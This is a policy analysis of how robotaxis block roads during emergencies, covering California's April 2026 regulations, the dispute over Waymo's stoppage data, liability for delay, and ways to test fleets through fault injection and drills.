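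NHTSA has responded to obstruction with a letter to companies. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes this July request, which asked them to improve how their vehicles interact with first responders, and notes that the agency has also been willing to use its recall powers. A recall over blocked roads alone would be harder to justify than one over construction zones, because federal law defines vehicle safety mainly in terms of accidents. NHTSA's data collection also focuses on accidents. Companies must report crashes to the agency, and reported 927 in a recent 12-month period, but those reports need not include a robotaxi that blocks a street for an hour without being hit.

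### California's rules of April 2026

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether automated vehicles may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted the biggest revision of its autonomous vehicle rules since it first permitted driverless testing in 2018. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains most of the changes, several of which implement a 2024 law, AB 1777.

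**Emergency calls.** Since 1 July, companies have had to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls during the December blackout and spent most of two and a half hours waiting for an answer. If companies had met the new limit, the dispatchers would have waited at most 15 and a half minutes in total. The Assembly's overview lists no deadline for moving the vehicle, so a company could answer promptly and still have no crew to send.

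**Geofencing.** Local emergency officials can send companies an electronic message that closes an area to automated vehicles. Companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The deadline applies only to sending the instruction, although Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, describes a duty to ensure that vehicles can be out within two minutes. The DMV changed its draft after commenters objected that it went beyond the statute, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The company "must issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. A robotaxi that is boxed in or waiting for a remote assistant could therefore stay where it is without the company missing the deadline. The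 DMV can still restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose vehicles remain in the area, depending on the circumstances.

Police previously could not ticket a car with no driver, but they can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The Assembly's overview dates this power from 1 January, but the DMV's start date was 1 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). The notices carry no set penalty, but the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit if the company fails to fix the problem. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the company to report its own violations.

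A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies applying for a permit must describe theirs, covering hardware, software and operations, but may choose which standards to follow. They must also explain how their vehicles reach a minimal risk condition, and what happens if the driving system fails too badly to do so. They don't have to submit all the evidence, which the DMV thought could be too technical and voluminous. The DMV can question a weak argument, but it has to ask for more information to check whether the evidence supports a persuasive one.

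**Remote staff.** Remote assistants need training and a valid driving licence, which can be from another country. They must be able to immobilise a vehicle and follow first responders' instructions. Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of cars have no such limit. The overview lists no minimum number of staff per vehicle. Senate Bill 1246, introduced by State Senator Dave Cortese, would limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

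### How the rules have worked since July

The July provisions were first tested three days after they took effect, when Waymo's cars jammed the streets around the Presidio. It is unclear whether the city sent a geofencing message, which could have kept more robotaxis out of the area but could not have cleared those already trapped in traffic. Neither the DMV nor the companies appear to have published how many notices police have issued, how many areas officials have closed or how quickly companies now answer the phone, so there is little evidence that the new duties have reduced blocking.

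The evidence on enforcement is better. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars were blocking streets in August 2023, it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. The April rules let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, hours, locations, roads or weather conditions. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by showing that the problem is fixed.

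California's freeway ban of November 2026 took this form, keeping Waymo's cars off state freeways but not city streets, as Kelety reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway operations nationwide, which affected five of the 13 areas where it operates, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The case shows that California will restrict a large company quickly over a risk of crashes, but the state has not visibly used the same power against a company for blocking streets.

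### The dispute over stoppage data

The DMV has also replaced its reports on interrupted automated driving with reports on "vehicle immobilisation". This category overlaps with the utilities commission's stoppage events but is narrower.

| | Stoppage event (utilities commission) | Vehicle immobilisation (DMV) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum length | 120 seconds | None |
| Location | Not limited to traffic lanes | Active traffic lane on a public road |
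| Help needed | Any outside assistance, including remote advice | Someone must retrieve or drive the vehicle |
| Count for 20 December 2025 | 1,593 | At most about 64, had the rule applied |

A robotaxi that waited 20 minutes for a remote assistant and then drove on would not count as immobilised. The DMV's reports are more useful for the worst cases because they must include how many minutes the vehicle stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's vehicles were immobilised at once.

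In the commission's rulemaking on robotaxi services, R.25-08-013, San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, also asked for the number, duration and location of stoppage events. Companies already give the commission detailed reports, but the city cannot see them because Waymo claims confidentiality. SFMTA argues that the data could reveal recurring problems, such as a depot too close to a critical city facility, and that emergency planners normally base their exercises on past failures. It wants the commission to decide in advance which kinds of data are presumptively public, because ride-hailing companies have litigated similar confidentiality claims for more than a decade.

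The city also asked the commission to work with the DMV on mandatory emergency plans. Companies would write them in consultation with local agencies, test them in joint exercises, and update them as their fleets or service areas grew. The requirements would increase with fleet size because the city believes more vehicles mean more systemic risk. The city wants a legal requirement partly because it has found companies most cooperative while a permit decision is pending.

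Waymo had argued in a filing two weeks before the city's that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for this rulemaking. It said its vehicles had recognised most of the dark signals, it had already changed how they handle blackouts, and it had incident managers on duty around the clock, supported by more than 100 specialists. It reserved the right to keep secret all stoppage data except the December totals.

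Waymo's objection that raw totals include routine stops is partly fair, but it is a reason to publish more detail rather than keep the data secret. A list of stops with durations and approximate locations would let readers distinguish a two-minute wait behind a van from an hour-long stop in front of a tram. Publishing exact positions at every moment might reveal too much to competitors, so a delay or some rounding would be reasonable. Waymo's claim that it has fixed the problem is hard to assess without the data it wants to withhold.

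The California Public Utilities Commission has not settled the dispute, and the proceeding remains open. Its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) appeared on 4 September, and the commission can vote on it no earlier than 8 October. The proposal covers permit reinstatement, airports, new vehicle types and similar matters, but not stoppage data or emergency plans. San Francisco had asked for resilience to be an early focus, but the proposal leaves only the issue of children riding alone for the rest of the first track.

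The proposal may still help the city by making more details of operational design domains public, including maps, hours, road types and speeds, despite Tesla's argument that the domains contain trade secrets. It would still protect the technical information behind them. The commission could treat stoppages the same way by publishing when and where vehicles stopped and keeping sensor records confidential.

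On 14 August, six weeks after the Presidio jam, California Public Utilities Commission staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled robotaxis could block streets and trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco blackout. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) found the protest out of scope because staff could judge only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. Staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders and the public during major disruptions, but left road safety to the DMV and wider policy to the open rulemaking.

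The DMV grants a permit if the vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, and the commission concentrates on passengers. Neither test clearly covers people delayed on a tram. San Francisco had already faced this gap in 2023, when the commission approved Waymo's paid service. SFMTA complained that the commission did so despite evidence of almost 600 incidents of street interference, without investigating them or setting any benchmark for improvement. A legal challenge to the approval failed.

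### China after Wuhan

China's central government stopped issuing robotaxi permits after the mass stoppage in Wuhan and resumed in the summer. The conditions companies had to meet before then do not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell whether the pause forced them to fix anything in particular.

China was already stricter about remote staff. In December 2023, its transport ministry issued guidance that allows fully driverless taxis to rely on remote safety staff in approved areas, with at least one person for every three vehicles. Waymo has about one for every 43, although its assistants respond to requests rather than watch particular cars. Even China's ratio would not have been enough to free 100 cars quickly in Wuhan if they had lost their connection. Under July's mandatory standard, level 3 cars should aim for the roadside. This rule deals more directly with obstruction, but it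 has not taken effect yet.

### Who pays for a blocked road?

When a robotaxi hits a cyclist, the law has an established way to handle the case, since there is an injured person, a bill and an insurer. A blocked road causes a small loss to each of many people. If 200 people lose half an hour each and value their time at $20 an hour, the total loss is $2,000, but each person loses only $10, which nobody would go to court over.

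Most people who sued over income lost because of stalled robotaxis would lose, because courts rarely award compensation for negligence that causes only financial loss, without injury or property damage. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income when a huge gas leak drove away their customers. A shop blocked by stalled robotaxis would face the same obstacle. A city can sue over a public nuisance, which includes unlawfully obstructing a street, but a private person has to show a kind of harm that the rest of the public did not suffer.

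A patient whose ambulance was delayed must prove that the delay caused their injury. Suppose a delay lowers the chance of survival from 60% to 45%. Of 100 such patients, 55 die, and 40 of them would have died even without the delay. The probability that the delay caused a particular death is 15 in 55, or 27%. A court that requires a probability above 50% would reject every claim, though the delay killed 15 people. California's courts have refused to compensate patients for a lost chance alone.

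Complaining to the utilities commission would not help much either. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), issued in a case about minors riding alone in Waymo's cars, explains that the commission can usually order a company only to refund or adjust what it charged. The driver stuck behind a robotaxi paid no fare, so there is nothing to refund. The commission can also impose fines, but the money goes to the state, not to the victims or to the city whose staff moved the car.

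Public agencies have trouble recovering their costs. In 1986 a California appeals court held that a county could not recover what it had spent policing protests at a nuclear power plant unless a statute allowed it. Police can tow a vehicle that obstructs traffic and charge its owner for the tow, storage and administration. But if an officer drives the robotaxi to the kerb instead, which is faster for everyone, there is no tow to charge for. Towing charges also don't cover the time that San Francisco's dispatchers spent on the phone to Waymo.

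European liability law doesn't cover delay either. German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable for deaths, injuries and damaged property even without fault, but not for delay alone. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover destroyed data but not lost time. The British Act is more promising because it will let the government order a company to make good, or compensate for, the inconvenience that its failures or its vehicles' traffic infractions cause, without each delayed driver having to sue.

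A fixed charge would be simpler still. English highway authorities can already charge utility companies up to £2,500 a day for digging up the busiest roads at busy times. California could charge robotaxi companies by the minute for blocking a lane and add a fee whenever a public employee has to move a car. That would probably require a new state law, and the city would need access to reliable records of when each car stopped and left.

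## How much blocking is acceptable, and how can a fleet be tested before an emergency?

Only a ban can guarantee that robotaxis never block a road, so any rule that lets them operate has to allow some blocking. A vehicle that stops whenever it is uncertain hits fewer people but blocks the road more often. Setting it to stop less readily reduces blocking but means it hits more people, unless its makers also make it better at judging when to stop.

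### What crash figures leave out

The best argument for tolerating some blocking is Waymo's crash record. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 0.67 crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, or 841 fewer crashes. The same comparison gives 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

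An independent study broadly agrees. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The study covered about 50 million miles, and the results varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where the evidence of blocking is strongest. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample.

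Neither study measures obstruction. Waymo's comparison also includes only crashes in which something touched a Waymo vehicle, and its human benchmark excludes freeways. The comparison omits the collision beside a stranded Waymo car on US 101 if neither of the colliding vehicles touched that car, and any harm to a patient in a delayed ambulance. Koopman has argued that such safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

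The crash data suggest that caution may increase the risk of being hit from behind. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and Waymo reduced them by only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at junctions. A car that brakes or stops unexpectedly is more likely to be hit from behind. But the category also includes crashes in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle in front, so the figure doesn't prove that caution is the cause.

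### Weighing delay against injury

On the illustrative scale used earlier, one point is a one-in-a-million chance of a serious injury. Avoiding 55 serious crashes in 271.3 million miles prevents about 203 points of harm per 1,000 miles. A car stopped in a city lane causes 5 points of harm a minute to the people it blocks. By this rough comparison, a robotaxi would have to block a lane for about 40 minutes per 1,000 miles to cancel out its safety benefit.

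That limit allows a lot of blocking. Waymo's cars average roughly 190 miles a day, so each would have to stand in a traffic lane for nearly eight minutes every day to reach it. Even if delay were five times as harmful as the scale assumes, the limit would still be eight minutes per 1,000 miles. An injury can also be permanent, while most delays are soon forgotten. Punishing every stop could lead to more crashes like Cruise's, in which the car should have stayed still.

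Avoiding crashes also prevents blocked roads, but this adds little to the case for robotaxis. If each of the 841 avoided crashes would have closed a lane for an hour, avoiding them prevented about 11 seconds of blocking per 1,000 miles.

The best argument against tolerating blocking is that most of it may not be necessary for the safety benefit. Nearly half of the avoided injury crashes were collisions between vehicles at junctions, almost all of them presumably on ordinary days, so waiting ten minutes at a dark signal for a remote assistant probably contributed very little to that result. Waymo has since changed how its cars handle power cuts, which suggests that it also considered some of the waiting avoidable. The same fleet that waited too long at dark junctions also drove into closed freeway lanes, so making it more or less cautious overall would not have fixed both problems.

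The harm also falls on people who never chose to ride in a robotaxi, and it can be worst when they most need the road. An average over 271 million mostly ordinary miles is a poor guide to what happens on a night when a third of the city has no power.

### Frequency, place and duration

Kröger and Brettin report that *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging whether a minimal risk condition is acceptable by how often the vehicle performs the manoeuvre, how risky the stopping place is, and how quickly somebody resolves the stop. A lane stop that would be intolerable every day might be acceptable once in several years if help arrives within minutes.

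The length of a stop matters for safety as well as delay. Kröger and Brettin point out that even a stop on the shoulder may not stay safe, because traffic around the vehicle can change.

These three factors can be combined into one number. If a fleet drives *M* miles and its *i*-th stop lasts *D*ᵢ minutes in a place with weight *w*ᵢ, the blocking score is

*B* = (1,000/*M*) × (*w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + …).

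If every traffic lane has a weight of 1 and everywhere else has a weight of 0, the score is the number of vehicle-minutes of blocked lane per 1,000 miles. A city could give tram tracks or the exit of a fire station a weight of 10. The score doesn't measure the crash risk to a car stopped on a motorway shoulder, so it has to be used alongside injury figures. Stops after a collision should be counted separately, so that a company can't improve its score by moving a car with somebody underneath it.

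Two fleets with very different patterns of stops can still get the same score. One might stop four times per 1,000 miles for 30 seconds each time, and the other once per 15,000 miles for half an hour. Both block a lane for an average of two minutes per 1,000 miles, but few people would notice the 30-second stops, while a half-hour stop could hold up an ambulance. Counting the stops longer than, say, ten minutes would show the difference.

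Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the score for its fleet. In its public reports, the company redacts how long stoppages last and where its cars stop away from the kerb, according to *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece by a public transport campaigner.

### A limit on simultaneous stops

As the beta-factor example showed, averages hide mass stoppages. Waymo's cars had 1,593 stoppage events in the December blackout. If these had lasted ten minutes on average and all been in traffic lanes, they would have blocked lanes for about 266 hours. Spread over the four million miles the fleet drives in a week, that adds four minutes per 1,000 miles, a tenth of the break-even figure. Spread over a year's driving, it adds about five seconds per 1,000 miles. A company could therefore meet a strict annual limit even if its cars blocked traffic across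 a city for one evening every year.

A fleet needs a limit on how many vehicles may block lanes at the same time. A fixed number for each district is better than a percentage of the fleet, because 1% of 1,000 cars is 10 and 1% of 10,000 is 100, while the streets stay the same width. A sensible basis for that number is how many cars the company can clear. If ten crews can reach the district and each needs 45 minutes to remove a car, the company can promise to clear at most ten stranded cars within 45 minutes.

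The limit should also specify a duration. Ten cars that pause for 20 seconds are harmless, so a rule might cover only cars that have blocked a lane for more than five minutes. How often a fleet may exceed the limit is a political choice. Once a year may be too often for San Francisco, which had two mass stoppages between December 2025 and July 2026.

### Testing the vehicles

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something and watch what the vehicle does. They might cut one power supply, freeze the perception software or feed the car a false radar reading. Choosing the faults is the hard part. *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested driving software from Nvidia and Baidu with both random faults and faults that a statistical model selected as likely to be dangerous. The model found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four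 hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. A long series of harmless random faults is therefore weak evidence that a car can handle the dangerous ones.

Testing whether the car stops is not enough either. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings is not a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end in a minimal risk condition. Testers should therefore repeat each fault with a cyclist alongside, a truck close behind or a tram track underneath, and check that the car changes its manoeuvre to suit.

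Simulation can cover thousands of such combinations, as well as whole fleets. A simulated blackout could show how many cars get stuck if the fleet doubles, or if remote assistants take 45 seconds instead of 30. But the answer depends on the programmers' assumptions about how stuck cars obstruct others, which no company has published. Waymo could check a simulation against its records by starting it with the conditions at noon on 20 December and seeing whether it reproduces the 1,593 stops.

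A company can test its vehicles, their stored maps and their stopping rules together by deliberately cutting the network connection. Netflix has long used a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to fix the weaknesses it exposes. A robotaxi company could begin on a closed track, then disconnect a few empty cars late at night, and later a tenth of the cars in a district. It would avoid cutting off occupied cars at rush hour, since that would cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. It would count how many cars reached a legal parking place and how many headed for the same one.

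After the blackout, several experts suspected that a loss of mobile service had cut the cars off from their remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, said that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without mobile service but that regulators had required a connection, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. In its filing, Waymo instead blamed a backlog of requests. Published results from a network test would at least have shown what the cars do when the connection fails.

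### Rehearsing with staff and cities

A surge drill tests the remote assistants. Software sends them recorded scenes from dark junctions at, for example, three times the normal rate, while real requests go to the front of the queue. The company measures how long answers take, how many are wrong, and how quickly reserve staff start work. In slides from 2026, Koopman lists steps that must succeed for remote help to be safe: the vehicle recognises an unusual situation and reduces the risk, it calls for help over a reliable connection, a triage process finds a skilled assistant, and the assistant understands the scene. A drill that begins with requests already in the queue skips the first two steps, so tests with real vehicles are still needed.

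In a tabletop exercise, company and city staff talk through an invented emergency. This is cheap and can reveal, for instance, that each side expects the other to send a tow truck. It can't show how long a dispatcher would spend on hold, which an on-road exercise can because people call the hotline and move real cars. San Francisco's transport agency has asked for both kinds of exercise, and Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills at its own test sites with city officials present.

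Past failures provide both the script and the measurements for an on-road exercise:

| Event in the exercise | What to time | What happened in a real event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests about dark signals surge | Time until the company stops accepting rides | About 55 minutes |
| A car blocks an ambulance | Time until the lane is clear | Ambulance 40 minutes late |
| The city orders cars to avoid a fire scene | Time until the last car has left | Dispatcher still on hold after 21 minutes |
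| Tow trucks set out into a traffic jam | Time until they remove the cars | Three to four hours in some cases |

The first three rows come from the blackout and the last from the Independence Day fireworks, when tow trucks could not get through the traffic, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The city's advance planning and a geofence to manage traffic did not keep cars from stalling in travel lanes during the fireworks.

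Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, companies present this evidence as a safety case so that others can judge whether it is enough. One claim might be that a citywide loss of network will leave at most ten cars stopped in traffic lanes for more than five minutes. Fault injection, simulation and network tests would support the claim, and an independent assessor would look for gaps in the reasoning.

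UL 4600 sets no limit on blocking, so a company could write a well-argued safety case for a limit the city would never accept. But the standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is false. If the case claims that fewer than 50 cars will block lanes in an outage and 50 do, the company has to revise the argument as well as the software.

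### Why mileage proves little about a fleet

Miles are useful evidence about crashes because each mile is another chance to crash. If an event happens at random *r* times a year on average, the probability of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*), which falls to 5% when *rt* is about 3. So after *t* years without an event, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*t* a year. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

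In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same rule to miles driven. They calculated that driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. A fleet driving four million miles a week would cover that distance in about 16 months.

Those 16 months count as only 16 months of evidence about shared outages, however large the fleet. When a server fails, every car that depends on it is part of one event, whether there are 100 cars or 10,000. Adding cars adds miles but no new servers to observe. To show with 95% confidence that fleet-wide stops happen no more than once a year on average, a company needs three years without one. Showing that they happen no more than once in ten years takes 30 years without one. If one stop occurs during the three-year trial, the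 time required rises to about 4.7 years, and if two occur, it rises to 6.3.

Operating in several cities provides extra evidence only about failures that happen separately in each city. In one calendar year, a company operating in five cities with separate power grids gets five years of evidence about local blackouts, but only one year of evidence about a software update that reaches all five.

The cars also change within those three years. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its past miles. The problem is much worse for rare events. If a company makes one major change a year, and each change halves the value of all earlier evidence, its record is worth 1 year, then 1.5, then 1.75, and never reaches 2, so it always falls short of the three years needed. If each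 change preserves 80% of the value, the company reaches three years' worth of evidence only in the second half of the fifth year. These percentages are invented, but a company that keeps changing its fleet may never accumulate enough time without an incident to support its claim.

For the same reason, successful events are less reassuring than they seem. According to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026), Waymo responded to the mayor's criticism over the fireworks by saying that its cars had supported some of San Francisco's biggest events, including the football World Cup. Even if all six Bay Area matches went perfectly, the chance of trouble at the next comparable event could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

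### Proof before the earthquake

Drills can produce evidence faster than waiting for real emergencies. If a large blackout hits a city every two years on average, and a fleet passes 30 realistic blackout drills in a row, the chance that it fails in a real one is below about 10%, so blackouts should cause a mass stoppage less than once in 20 years. Showing this from normal operation alone would take 60 years without a mass stoppage. The drills would have to differ in time, place and traffic, because repeating the same scenario 30 times provides little more evidence than running it once. They also don't test for causes that nobody thought to rehearse.

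Critics of the industry have asked for this kind of evidence. After the blackout, Koopman demanded proof that companies can handle an earthquake. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Smith and Wansley (2026) argue that officials should not wait for an emergency to find out whether companies can meet their obligations. They want regulators to require companies to take part in simulations of different kinds of emergency (quoted in Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Smith adds that planning should cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and a public that has come to depend on automated vehicles. If many households gave up their cars, a fleet that parked safely in an earthquake would leave them without a way to evacuate.

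No exercise can reproduce an earthquake, but its main effects on a fleet are fairly predictable: dark traffic signals, no phone network, damaged roads, far more calls to the hotline, and tow trucks that can't get through. These also need to be tested together, because the remedy for one may depend on something that another disables. Waymo's blackout map, for example, depends on the phone network.

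A company also can't test a fleet of 5,000 cars before it has one. Koopman and Missy Cummings both suggest extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. A regulator could let a company grow from 1,000 cars to 2,000 only after a successful exercise with the current fleet and a surge drill at the request rate expected from the larger one. The drill is needed because 2,000 cars could overwhelm the remote assistants even if the smaller fleet had a good record.
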